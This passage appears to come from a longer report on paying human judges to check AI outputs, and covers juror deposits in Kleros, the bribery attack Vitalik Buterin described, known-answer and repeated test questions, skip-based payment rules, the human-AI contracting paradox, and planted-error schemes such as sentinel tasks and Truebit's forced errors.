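So far we have treated the judge's chance of matching the verdict as fixed, but it depends on how the other judges vote. If they all flip coins, reading the case won't help her match them. In *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach study jurors who adjust to one another, don't care about the verdict itself, and are paid according to the share of jurors who voted as they did.

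In one model, a juror starts with a 50 percent chance of forming the correct opinion. Effort raises that chance if she is well informed and lowers it if she is misinformed. She doesn't know which type she is, but she can compare her opinions on past cases with the verdicts. If she was usually in the minority, she will vote against her own opinion.

Let *Q* be the extra payment a juror expects for voting for the correct answer instead of the wrong one. In the simulated version, she makes an effort only if *Q* is worth more than 2 units of effort. A well-informed juror's accuracy is then 1 − 1/*Q*, so raising *Q* from 3 to 10 raises it from 67 to 90 percent. *Q* plays the same role as *b* + *d* in the effort condition, except that it shrinks when the other jurors' votes are less informative.

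Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that, whatever the payments, there is an equilibrium in which nobody makes any effort. They also prove that for each equilibrium in which the verdict is probably right, there is another in which everyone votes the other way and the verdict is wrong with the same probability. The payments are the same in both, because they depend only on how the votes divide.

The paper simulated 100 jurors over 50 rounds to see which equilibrium they might reach. The jurors began by making some effort and voting honestly, then responded to how the others had just voted. One payment rule rewarded the majority and gave the minority nothing. Another made the majority share a reward and the minority share an equally large loss. Under both rules, verdicts were close to random when the payments were too small. Above a threshold, the majority nearly always reached the right answer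 if enough jurors were well informed, and nearly always the wrong one if too many were misinformed. The lack of a qualitative difference between the rules fits the effort condition, where only the gap between winning and losing matters.

If the jurors' initial effort was too low, their verdicts stayed mostly random even with payments that otherwise worked. The researchers also calculated the cheapest payments under which 75 percent of jurors voting correctly would be an equilibrium, but with these payments, effort collapsed and verdicts became random when about half the jurors were misinformed. The payments hardly changed when the vote was nearly tied, so jurors cut their effort after a close vote, which made the next vote even closer.

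Caragiannis and Schwartzbach expect real jurors to be well informed on average, which is plausible for a dispute about a website. That assumption is less safe for outputs from AI models that developers have trained to win approval. If most judges find an incorrect answer convincing, the few who spot the mistake will lose their deposits for saying so, and larger deposits will make them more reluctant to speak up.

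### Bribes that cost nothing

Someone who wants a false verdict can take advantage of the fact that jurors only want to be on the winning side. Lesaege and colleagues discuss an attack that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described in 2015. The attacker promises to pay jurors who vote for the false answer, but only if that answer loses. Suppose jurors gain or lose $7.15 and she promises $15:

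| | True answer wins | False answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the true answer | gain $7.15 | lose $7.15 |
| Vote for the false answer without the promise | lose $7.15 | gain $7.15 |
| Vote for the false answer with the promise | gain $7.85 | gain $7.15 |

With the promise, voting for the false answer pays better whatever the other jurors do. If all the jurors reason this way, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. She has to promise slightly more than *b* + *d*, so a larger deposit forces her to set aside more money but doesn't make a successful attack more expensive.

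Kleros relies mainly on appeals to defend against this attack. Jurors will doubt the attacker's promise unless she can keep it through later rounds, and each appeal roughly doubles the number of jurors she must cover. George calculated that, under the settings then used in Kleros's highest court, she would need to lock up about 110 million PNK, or 14 percent of the supply. He also describes a cheaper version, in which she pays for every appeal herself and bribes only the last panel. Buterin suggested that jurors could take the bribe with a set probability, so that the true answer sometimes wins and the attacker has to pay.

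Most labels are worth too little to attract such an attack, but a verdict on whether an AI system is safe to sell could be worth millions to its developer. In the discussion of *KIP-85*, George explained that Kleros has generally avoided letting a small first panel make the final decision, partly because an attacker would have only a few people to bribe. A labelling company that takes the majority of three raters and allows no appeal lets a small panel make the final decision.

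### Guessing and judging

In *Guessing Is Not Judging*, Hochgürtel and the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmüller argue that Kleros pays jurors to predict the majority's vote, not to decide who is right. Suppose a juror is 80 percent sure that Bob ignored the specifications but thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other jurors will side with Bob. If she gains $7.15 for voting with the majority and loses $7.15 for voting against it, she expects to gain $2.86 by voting for Bob and to lose $2.86 by voting honestly for Alice, a difference of $5.72.

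Kleros's answer depends on focal points. Lesaege and colleagues expect jurors to vote for the honest and fair outcome because each expects the others to do the same. Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller reply that people usually settle a dispute if the right outcome is obvious, so the cases that reach a jury may have no focal point. Where one exists, it could be a shared prejudice or misconception. The payment rule rewards jurors for agreeing on these "phony focal points", as they call them, just as it does for agreeing on the truth. They add that even correctly predicting the other jurors' votes is not a legal judgment, because arbitrators are supposed to weigh arguments and give reasons.

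Kleros had already told an earlier critic that jurors assess evidence and apply norms much as judges and arbitrators do, and are unlikely to face a choice as arbitrary as picking digits. Its reply, which appears in Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, fairly describes what jurors have to work with, but doesn't explain why a juror who has assessed the evidence would vote for her own conclusion when she expects to be outvoted.

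The behaviour of Kleros's jurors gives the critics some support. According to *KIP-87*, jurors in the busiest court of 2025, where votes were visible, often followed the votes already cast instead of forming their own view. Appeal panels also tended to repeat the previous ruling. George had argued that visible votes were tolerable where people would appeal against bad rulings, since a juror would still want to vote for the eventual winner. But if appeal jurors follow the first panel, copying that panel is a good way to pick the eventual winner. A high rate of coherence may also partly reflect copying, which makes it a poor estimate of how often careful jurors agree.

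Hiding the votes prevents jurors from copying each other, but they can still guess. Kleros has considered requiring jurors to justify their votes and letting others challenge those who don't. That would make it harder to vote without reading the case, but less so now that a chatbot can write a plausible justification.

The legal part of the objection matters less for AI outputs. A developer doesn't need a rater's verdict to count as a legal judgment, and could use labels produced by guessing if they were reliably correct. The argument about settlement is also weaker, because AI outputs reach judges unfiltered. But phony focal points are more dangerous, because if raters converge on approving long, confident answers, a model trained on their labels will produce more of them.

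### Kleros and AI

Kleros has looked for ways to reduce what outvoted jurors lose in contested cases. Under a scheme in its *Uncommon answers*, each juror votes and also predicts how the votes will divide. An outvoted juror loses nearly her whole deposit if the other jurors expected almost nobody to vote as she did, but only 60 percent of it if they expected 40 percent of jurors to agree with her.

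Kleros works through an example in which 90 percent of cases are clear and the rest are contested. Careful jurors vote for the winning answer 99 percent of the time in clear cases and 60 percent in contested ones, and one answer wins 85 percent of all cases. If careful reading costs $5, an ordinary scheme needs a deposit of about $43, while the adjustable one needs about $45. But under the adjustable scheme, a careful juror who is outvoted in a contested case loses $27 instead of $43, and her average loss over all cases falls from about $2.10 to $1.50. The calculation ignores the payments needed to make jurors predict honestly. Kleros (2026) describes the idea as research that it could build into the next version of its court.

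In most of Kleros's work with AI, the AI is the judge rather than what is judged. In 2025 Kleros opened an Automated Curation Court, with rules and fees adapted to AI jurors, and ran test cases to see how different AI tools responded to the court's incentives. It also gave language models past and current cases to compare their decisions with those of human jurors.

In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Kleros's founder Federico Ast and two colleagues describe giving two models 99 disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, along with the rules that human jurors had followed. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' result. A newer version, Opus 4.8, agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 cases, and 10 of the other 11 rulings moved in Lemon's favour.

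The comparison shows why deposits would be awkward in this court. If human jurors sided with the company about as often as Opus 4.7 did, someone who always voted for the company would match the verdict 86 percent of the time. The deposit would have to be about six times the gain to make that strategy unprofitable. The comparison doesn't measure accuracy, since a jury can be wrong.

In his 2025 talk *Building Ethical AI*, Ast also suggested using Kleros juries to validate AI systems and hold them accountable, but the talk's published summary gives no results. Lesaege and colleagues had earlier outlined a way to use deposits for small tasks like those on Mechanical Turk. Several workers would put up deposits and answer the same question. If their answers differed and nobody admitted a mistake, a jury would decide, and those it ruled against would lose part of their deposits to the others. If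 the task were judging AI outputs, workers who expected disagreement would have a reason to read carefully. But if they all approved an output without reading it, their answers would match, so the case wouldn't go to a jury and they would all keep their deposits.

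## Test questions with known answers

A deposit that depends on the majority's verdict gives a judge a reason to predict other people's votes. A principal can avoid this by scoring her on *known-answer questions*, often called golden questions, whose correct answers it already has. It mixes some into her ordinary work without identifying them, uses her answers to estimate how careful she is, and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

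Any case might be a test, so the judge has a reason to read them all, but the reward for each test has to cover the cases that aren't tests. In the earlier example, $1 per correct answer is enough to make a judge careful when the principal can check every case. If only one case in ten is a test, the principal has to pay $10 per correct test answer. The principal spends the same on average, but the judge's pay depends more on luck, and a tenth of her work produces answers that the principal already had.

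### A bonus for passing

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse a pass-or-fail bonus in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. One version uses their coin-flipping model, in which a judge reads a share η of her cases carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If the test questions have clear answers, she gets each one right with probability (1 + η)/2, so a judge who gets 90 out of 100 right has probably read about 80 percent of her cases carefully. The company pays her a base amount *W_0* whatever the result and adds a bonus *W_b* if its estimate of η reaches a threshold.

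The judge in the model is *risk-averse*, meaning she would rather have a guaranteed $10 than an even chance of $20 or nothing. Imperfect tests therefore cost the company money, because a careful judge sometimes fails through bad luck and won't take the job unless the company pays her extra for that risk. If she cared only about her average pay, a single test question would be enough.

Adding test questions makes a careful judge less likely to fail by bad luck. If her care stayed fixed at a level above the threshold, her chance of failing would shrink exponentially with the number of questions. But when the test becomes more reliable, she can be less careful and still expect to pass.

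For example, suppose that the cost of care rises with the square of η, and that a pass mark of 85 out of 100 test questions leads a judge to read 80 percent of her cases. She fails about 4 percent of the time. The company then increases the number of questions to 400 and keeps the pass mark at 85 percent. She would fail less than once in a thousand times if she still read 80 percent of her cases, but she does better by reading only about 77 percent and failing about 2 percent of the time. The company can bring her back to 80 percent by raising the pass mark to about 87 percent, but she will still fail about 2 percent of the time, which is half as often as with 100 questions.

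The same thing happens with any large number of questions, *n*. A little extra care greatly raises a judge's chance of passing if she is close to the threshold, but hardly raises it if she is far above. She therefore settles just above the threshold, at a distance proportional to √(log *n*/*n*), where the benefit to her of a little more care equals the effort it takes. At that distance, her chance of failing is proportional to 1/√(*n* log *n*), and the company's loss from being unable to observe her care shrinks at the same rate. To halve the loss, a company with 100 test questions would need about 320.

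Earlier theory found that the loss shrinks exponentially, but it assumed that people choose from a short list of effort levels, such as careful or careless, and so can't cut back slightly. For labelling, it seems more realistic to assume that judges decide case by case how closely to read, which lets them make small cuts in effort.

The company can reduce the loss faster by paying for each correct test answer, because an unlucky slip then costs the judge one payment instead of the whole bonus. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Liu and colleagues prove in a companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, that no contract achieves a faster rate. A pass mark, however, gives the company clearer control over how careful judges are.

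### Which questions make good tests

Liu and colleagues argue that a test question should have the same format as the ordinary cases and an answer that is certain. If people split 60 to 40 over two chatbot answers, a careful judge picks the majority's choice 60 percent of the time and a judge who flips a coin picks it 50 percent of the time. To tell these two judges apart, the company would need dozens of times more questions than if careful judges were right 95 percent of the time. If the tests look different from the ordinary cases, a judge can read the tests carefully and skim everything else.

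To find suitable questions cheaply, the company uses a reward model, which estimates the probability *p* that people prefer the first answer in each pair. The certainty score is 2|*p* − ½|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when *p* is 0 or 1. The company takes the pairs with the highest scores, and experts can then remove bad ones. The researchers checked this method on six sets of preference labels. In most of the sets, the model's predictions matched the existing labels for more than 90 percent of the pairs in the top-scoring tenth.

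This agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct. In one of the six sets, the labels came from GPT-4, so the agreement was between two AI models. And if earlier judges consistently preferred confidently stated mistakes, a reward model trained on their labels would predict those preferences with high certainty. The tests would then penalize a judge for noticing the mistake.

The researchers also ran an experiment on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Ninety people each chose the safer answer in nine pairs of chatbot answers, mostly to troubling requests such as how to smuggle weapons. Two of the nine pairs were test questions, which looked like the others to half the participants. The other half saw the same two questions with an added sentence identifying them as attention checks and giving the response to select. Everyone earned £1, and those who got both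 tests right earned another 50p.

| Accuracy on the seven ordinary questions | Disguised tests | Labelled tests |
|---|---|---|
| People who passed both tests | 92.2% | 90.3% |
| People who failed at least one | 81.1% | 83.3% |

The disguised tests were somewhat better than the labelled ones at separating more accurate people from less accurate ones. The gap was 11 percentage points with disguised tests and 7 with labelled ones, or about 0.8 and 0.5 of a question. This is weak evidence, because each group had only 45 people. Some careful people may also have failed the labelled tests. As printed in the paper, one label told participants to select the answer that explained how to humiliate a former partner on social media, although the general instructions asked for the safer answer.

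The paper suggests that disguised tests may also encourage people to be more careful, but its experiment can't show this. It offered both groups the same bonus and had no comparison group that received the money unconditionally. Careful people would pass more often than careless ones even if the bonus changed nobody's behaviour, so the result is evidence only about how well the tests sort judges. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Christopher Harris that provides some evidence of motivation, finding that bonuses based on known-answer questions made crowd workers more accurate.

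### When there is no agreed answer

A company that collects labels on matters of taste could ask an expert to recheck some of each judge's work. But a disagreement doesn't show that the judge was careless, because the expert's tastes may differ. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculated the lowest error rate that any such check could achieve on four sets of preference labels. On three of them, the expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels to distinguish a fully careful judge from a less careful one with reasonable reliability. For a judge who produces 1,000 labels a week, that could mean rechecking several hundred every week. A company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling, though it would still need to check their work.

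They propose *self-consistency monitoring* instead. The company shows a judge some of the same pairs twice and counts how often she makes the same choice. If a careful judge repeats her choice with probability *s*, a judge who is careful on a share η of cases repeats hers with probability

½ + η(*s* − ½).

If *s* is 95 percent, a careful judge gives the same answer to a repeated pair 95 percent of the time, while someone flipping a coin does so 50 percent of the time, a gap of 45 percentage points. When 70 percent of people prefer one answer, a careful judge agrees with another careful person 58 percent of the time, only 8 points more often than a coin-flipper would. The number of checks needed for a given precision rises roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so comparing a judge with someone else would take about 30 times as many checks as comparing her with herself. The company can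 pay her a bonus if she is consistent on enough of the repeated pairs, just as it would with known-answer questions.

This method's weakness is that it assumes careless judges choose at random. A judge who always picks the longer answer, or who pastes both into a chatbot and copies its choice, could be highly consistent without reading either. Swapping the order of the two answers would catch a judge who always picks the first, but not one who always picks the longer. A judge could also keep notes and look up what she chose the first time. Judges have a reason to do these things once money depends on consistency.

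Known-answer and repeated questions are impractical when the judges are ordinary users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to her own question and asks which she prefers. OpenAI doesn't know which she ought to prefer and can't require her to judge the same pair again. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest that the company generate the two answers with models of unequal quality. If careful users choose the better model's answer 70 percent of the time and users who pick at random choose it 50 percent of the time, a user who chooses it 60 percent of the time is probably careful about half the time.

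To make this inference, the company must know how often careful users prefer the better model. A user who chooses it 60 percent of the time might be fully careful and comparing two nearly equal models, or careful a fifth of the time and comparing models of which one is always better. Cai and Li would estimate the rate for careful users from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts, and for most of their analysis they assume it is the same for every user. With 50 labels and a true rate of 70 percent, the typical sampling error is about 6.5 percentage points. That error alone means the user at 60 percent could plausibly be careful between 38 and 74 percent of the time. A careful user who likes the weaker model's style would also look careless.

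Cai and Li use their estimates to discard careless users' labels and report that models trained on the remaining labels perform better. They don't pay anyone. If a company paid users for choosing the better model's answer, users would have a reason to learn to recognize that model's style and always pick its answers.

### Letting judges skip

The schemes so far make a judge guess when she is unsure of an answer. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lets her say "I'm not sure" and sets her pay so that she does this only when her confidence is below a level *T*. Her pay starts at a fixed amount. For each test question, the principal multiplies it by 1/*T* if she answers correctly, leaves it unchanged if she skips, and cuts it to zero if she answers incorrectly. If she has probability *p* of being right, answering multiplies her expected pay by *p*/*T*, which is more than 1 only when *p*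 is above *T*.

In the example that gives the paper its title, *T* is one half and there are three test questions. Pay starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer, up to 80 cents. A judge choosing between two chatbot answers would have no reason to skip, because she is always at least 50 percent confident in the one she favors. With *T* at 75 percent and the same maximum, pay would start at 33.75 cents and rise by a third with each right answer. If she were 95, 90 and 60 percent sure of her three answers, her expected pay would be 41 cents for answering all three and 51 cents for skipping the last.

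A single mistake on a test wipes out all the pay that depends on the tests. Shah and Zhou prove that no gentler rule is incentive compatible if a judge must get the minimum payment whenever all the test answers she attempts are wrong. Suppose the minimum is zero. A judge whose confidence is exactly *T* has to be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

pay for skipping = *T* × pay if right + (1 − *T*) × pay if wrong.

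Suppose a judge gets one test question wrong and skips the rest, so she earns nothing. By this equation, if she had answered one of the skipped questions, her possible payments for a right answer and a wrong answer would also have to average zero. Neither payment can be negative, so both must be zero. Repeating the argument for each skipped question shows that she earns nothing after any mistake, however many other answers she gets right.

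The rule discourages guessing. Under this rule, a judge who guesses on three two-option test questions expects to earn 10 cents, compared with 40 cents under a rule that pays a fixed amount for each right answer. With ten test questions, she expects to earn less than a tenth of a cent.

The rule is less effective at making judges work. With *T* at 75 percent, a judge who skips every question still earns 33.75 cents, and Shah and Zhou prove that a rule that paid nothing for this would not be incentive compatible. A judge who could become 95 percent sure of every answer by reading would expect about 69 cents, so she will read only if she values the effort for the whole batch at less than about 35 cents. The risk of earning nothing also increases with the number of test questions. If she answers 20 and has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right, she earns nothing 64 percent of the time.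 Shah and Zhou reply that crowd workers do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so their earnings average out. That wouldn't help a judge whose pay for a whole week depended on one set of tests.

They tested the rule in nine tasks on Mechanical Turk, including labelling images and transcribing speech. Each task had three versions, with 35 workers recruited for each. One version paid a fixed amount per correct answer and had no skip option, one used the rule, and one also asked workers how sure they were. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was similar or lower. In the multiple-choice tasks, majority votes were also usually more accurate, often with half as many errors or fewer.

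However, the workers got the skip option and the new payment rule together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the payment rule contributed. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They didn't expect workers to fully understand the rule after such brief exposure, and they didn't expect moderately different payment amounts to change the results much. The questions also had definite answers, so the results don't show whether people would know when to skip a persuasive but wrong chatbot answer.

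### How judges can pass without reading

Known-answer questions stop working if judges can identify them. Liu and colleagues warn that judges can do this by colluding, citing a 2018 paper by Checco, Bates and Demartini. Suppose a company has 100 test questions and gives each judge 20 of them at random, while each ordinary case goes to only one judge. If ten judges compare lists, any case that appears on more than one list must be a test. They would identify about 62 of the 100 this way, and could then read those carefully and skim everything else.

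The company can make this harder by sending ordinary cases to several judges or by replacing test questions often. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred test questions, and their reward model makes new ones easy to find. But this method picks the cases an AI model is most certain about, so a judge who asks a chatbot for every answer will probably pass, even if the chatbot is unreliable on harder cases.

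The two criteria for a good test also conflict. The questions with the most certain answers tend to be easier than the ordinary ones, even if they look the same. Suppose skimming gets 95 percent of the test questions right and careful reading gets 99 percent, while on hard cases they get 60 and 80 percent. If careful reading costs a judge an extra 40 cents per case and one case in ten is a test, the company has to pay $100 per correct test answer to make careful reading worthwhile. If it could test judges on the hard cases, $20 would be enough. With a bonus between $20 and $100, judges would skim, most would pass the tests, and the company would learn little about how they handle the hard cases.

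A company can pay specialists to settle some hard cases and use those cases as tests, although replacing the tests after judges have discussed them with each other would be expensive. It can also plant an error in a good output, so that it knows the right answer even if the error is hard to find. Neither method helps with questions on which careful specialists disagree. For those, the company can only compare a judge's answers with other judges' answers or with the same judge's earlier ones.

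## Keeping judges attentive when the AI is rarely wrong

Suppose 95 percent of a chatbot's answers are acceptable, and a judge must approve or reject each one. She is right 95 percent of the time if she approves everything unread, and 99 percent if she reads carefully and catches four faults in five. Reading an answer takes effort she values at $5 and makes her only four percentage points more accurate, so by the effort condition for deposits she must have $5/0.04 = $125 at stake on each answer. If unread approval must also earn her nothing on average, she would gain $6.25 for a right verdict and lose $118.75 for a wrong one.

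The required stake grows as the AI improves. A judge who still catches four faults in five needs $625 at stake when 99 percent of answers are acceptable, and $6,250 when 99.9 percent are. These figures assume she never rejects a good answer. If she wrongly rejects one good answer in a hundred, she is right more often by approving everything than by reading and reporting what she finds once fewer than about 1.2 percent of answers are faulty. A fee that is the same for every correct verdict then gives her no reason to read, however large it is.

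### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. Even when people and AI working together would produce the best results, a company may then rationally delay adopting a better AI, let the AI work unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

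Other economic models give similar results. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find that better AI can raise what an employer must pay workers, because an investment is more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) analyses one case in which people work at full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold, then abruptly cut back, and productivity falls.

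The Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. Suppose that 5 of every 100 answers are faulty, and that 4 of those 5 fall within a recognizable group of 10, such as answers that involve arithmetic. In that group 40 percent of answers are faulty, so a stake of about $16 is enough to get a judge who catches four faults in five to read them. Getting the judge to read the other 90 would take a stake of more than $560, so the company might reasonably leave them unread.

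### When pay depends only on accuracy

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. In their model, a judge receives an AI's answer, which is wrong with probability *p*. She chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, which costs her *c*(*e*). If the AI is wrong, she notices and corrects the mistake with probability *q*(*e*), and otherwise she submits the AI's answer. The final answer is therefore correct with probability

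1 − *p* + *p* · *q*(*e*).

Effort affects only the last term, which shrinks along with *p*.

In the paper's simplest example, *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, and the judge is risk-neutral (she cares only about her average pay). If she earns a fee *R* for each correct item, she maximizes *R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2 by choosing *e* = *pR*. To make her catch half of the errors, the principal has to set *R* at 0.5/*p*. That is $5 per correct item if the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time and $50 if it is wrong 1 percent of the time, although the effort costs her only 12.5 cents in both cases.

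The paper's first theorem covers risk-neutral judges whose pay is linear in the number of correct items. To sustain any given level of effort, the average payment must be at least *C*/*p*, where *C* is a constant that depends on that level. The second theorem allows risk-averse judges and any payment rule that never pays less for more correct items. The average payment must then be at least

μ⁻¹(*C* log(1/*p*)),

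where μ converts money into utility. This bound grows much more slowly. For a risk-neutral judge, it doubles when the error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, whereas the linear bound grows tenfold. But it still has no upper limit.

Ordinary known-answer questions don't help, because the AI is usually right about those too. If it is wrong on 1 percent of items, a judge who approves everything passes 99 percent of the tests. At that error rate, if the principal tests one item in ten, it must pay $500 per correct test answer to produce the same effort of 0.5.

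Paying judges for agreeing with one another can be even worse. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each of two judges catches half of the AI's errors. When one judge catches an error, the other is as likely to have missed it as to have caught it, so correcting the AI doesn't raise the first judge's chance of agreement. If the other judge catches fewer than half of the errors, correcting the AI lowers that chance.

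The theorems rest on assumptions that a principal can sometimes avoid. One is that pay depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so the judge earns no more for correcting an error than for leaving a good answer alone. If the principal instead pays a bounty of 0.5/*p* dollars for each error the judge corrects, where *p* is the AI's error rate, the judge makes the same effort and earns the bounty on a share 0.5*p* of items. The average cost is 25 cents per item at any error rate, and the principal only has to check the items on which the judge overruled the AI. Shao and Fang's separate fees for different correct answers use the same principle. But the bounty grows without limit as the error rate falls. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the bounty is $500 and the judge would earn it about once every 2,000 items.

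Yin and colleagues also require that payments never be negative, which rules out deposits. If deposits were allowed and the AI had an error rate of 1 percent, a judge who gained 37.5 cents for a correct item and lost $49.63 for an incorrect one would make an effort of 0.5, and her average pay of 12.5 cents would just compensate her for it. Deposits can therefore keep the principal's costs down, but the judge must deposit more as the AI improves, and people who dislike losses will refuse.

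The proof of the second theorem also requires a single payment rule to work at every possible error rate. A principal that knows the current rate can do better. At an error rate of 1 percent, it could offer a bonus of about $82 for judging a batch of 100 items with no mistakes. A judge who makes an effort of 0.5 earns this 61 percent of the time, so the bonus costs about 50 cents per item on average. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a bonus of $824 for judging 1,000 items with no mistakes costs the same per item. The theorem therefore shows that no single rule keeps working as the AI improves, but a principal could adjust the rule for each new model. It would still have to find out about every error the judge missed, even though it hired her to find those errors.

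### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues' own solution is for the principal to make the AI wrong on purpose in a small share of items, ρ, and pay the judge a bonus *b* for each *planted error* she corrects. They call these items sentinel tasks. The judge can't tell in advance which items are sentinel tasks, so she has a reason to examine every item. The principal already knows the right answers to the sentinel tasks, so can work out the judge's pay without finding any natural errors.

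She increases her effort until a little more of it costs as much as it adds to her expected bonus:

ρ · μ(*b*) · *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*),

where *q*′ and *c*′ are the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort. The AI's own error rate doesn't appear. In the simple example, the condition becomes *e* = ρ*b*. If 5 percent of items contain a planted error and each one caught earns her $10, she makes an effort of 0.5. She catches half of the planted errors, so the bonuses cost 0.05 × $10 × 0.5 = $0.25 per item.

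| Payment rule that produces an effort of 0.5 | Payment if the AI is wrong 10% of the time | Payment if the AI is wrong 1% of the time | Average cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for each correct item | $5 | $50 | $4.75, rising to $49.75 |
| Bounty for each natural error caught | $5 | $50 | $0.25 |
| Bonus for a flawless batch of 10 or 100 items | $8 | $82 | About $0.50 |
| Bonus for each planted error caught, at 5% of items | $10 | $10 | $0.25 |

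With planted errors, keeping judges attentive costs the same per item as the AI improves, but the judges catch fewer natural errors. At 25 cents per item, each natural error caught costs $5 when the AI's error rate is 10 percent, $50 when it is 1 percent and $500 when it is 0.1 percent. A company that loses $100 whenever an error gets through should pay for this checking at an error rate of 1 percent but not at 0.1 percent.

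The judge in this model must supply the right answer, so she can't earn bonuses by rejecting everything. If she only had to approve or reject, then with the same figures she would earn 50 cents per item by rejecting everything unread, compared with 12.5 cents, after subtracting her effort, for working honestly. The principal could also include outputs it knows to be good and charge her for rejecting them. If these made up another 5 percent of items, a charge of $7.50 each would remove the advantage of rejecting everything.

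Making convincing errors costs money too. If a specialist charges $20 for each one, planting them in 5 percent of items adds an average of $1 per item, four times as much as the bonuses. The principal could plant half as many errors and double the bonus, which in theory produces the same effort, but the judge's income would then depend more on luck.

The paper's experiments are computer simulations based on a survey of Americans after the 2020 election and a set of protein data. The simulated judges corrected the AI's errors exactly as often as the simple example predicts. The experiments combined planted errors with a method that sends judges the items on which the AI is most likely to be wrong. Compared with methods that didn't use planted errors, this reduced the budget needed for a given precision in the final estimates by about 80 percent for the survey and 70 percent for the protein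 data. These savings depend on people responding to the bonus as the model assumes, which the simulations can't test.

### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain designers reached a similar idea earlier. A blockchain relies on participants to check one another's work, and checking takes computing time. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, credit Luu and colleagues with identifying the *verifier's dilemma* in 2015. If the system deters everyone from cheating, a verifier does best by reporting success without checking. But if no verifier checks, the system no longer deters cheating.

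Zhao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make it an equilibrium for everyone to always be honest if verifiers report only success or failure, honest work always passes, and checking costs something. For example, if catching a cheat earns $125 and checking costs $5, a verifier checks only when she thinks at least 4 percent of submissions are false. Raising the reward lowers that percentage but never brings it to zero.

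According to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017), the dilemma caused a split in the Bitcoin blockchain on July 4, 2015, which temporarily disrupted the network.

Truebit is a proposed system in which people pay others to run large computations. Verifiers who were paid simply to check the results could take the money without checking. Paying only for errors found would work only if verifiers expected to find some, so Truebit pays for errors and makes sure that there are some.

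For each task, a solver commits to both a correct and an incorrect answer in scrambled form. A random draw then decides which one the solver must submit. About one time in a thousand, it picks the incorrect answer, which is called a forced error. Neither the solver nor the customer can predict the draw, and verifiers don't learn the result until the deadline for challenges has passed. A verifier who challenges a forced error wins a jackpot, and the solver then reveals the correct answer so that the customer doesn't end up with the wrong one. A verifier who raises a false alarm loses her deposit.

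The rarer the errors, the larger the prize for finding one must be. If checking a task costs $5 and one task in a thousand contains a forced error, a verifier needs a jackpot of at least $5,000 to break even. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that customers would have to pay between 5 and 50 times the cost of the task to fund verification. They suspected that verifiers would want more money than solvers for the same computing, because people dislike being paid sporadically.

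*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) later proposed dropping the forced errors and jackpots and requiring several chosen solvers each to submit an answer. A company could similarly ask judges to answer a question themselves before seeing the AI's answer. This would stop judges from approving answers unread, but it would lose most of the time the AI saves, and a judge could still copy an answer from another chatbot.

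On a blockchain, Truebit can settle any dispute over a computation with certainty by narrowing it to a single step that the whole network can check, but nobody can do that for a dispute over whether legal advice is sound. On the other hand, cheats on a blockchain respond to whether anyone is checking, whereas a chatbot doesn't usually make more mistakes because a particular judge has stopped reading. A judge who approves outputs without reading them lets existing errors through, and makes new ones more likely mainly when developers train the next model on those approvals.

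### How attentive people are

These models treat inattention as a choice, but people also miss rare things when they are trying to find them. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones. They knew how common cancerous cells were, and they took part for course credit, so they had no financial reason to skim.

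Taking the majority of seven students' answers missed cancerous cells more often, because the typical student was wrong about a cancerous cell more than half the time. A principal that scores judges against the majority verdict could therefore penalize those who catch rare errors.

Training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper on AI systems that pass some cases to people, cites a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets. Airports use a form of planted error, in which X-ray software can insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag and then tell the screener whether she caught it.

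Epping and colleagues tested something similar with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform that runs contests in labelling medical images. A third of the images were test items with known answers. Contestants learned whether they were right after each test item, and their scores on these items decided who won prizes of up to $30. Of the other images, 20 percent showed cancerous cells. When 20 percent of the test items did too, contestants missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells in the other images and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 percent of the healthy ones. When 50 percent of the test items showed cancerous cells, contestants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

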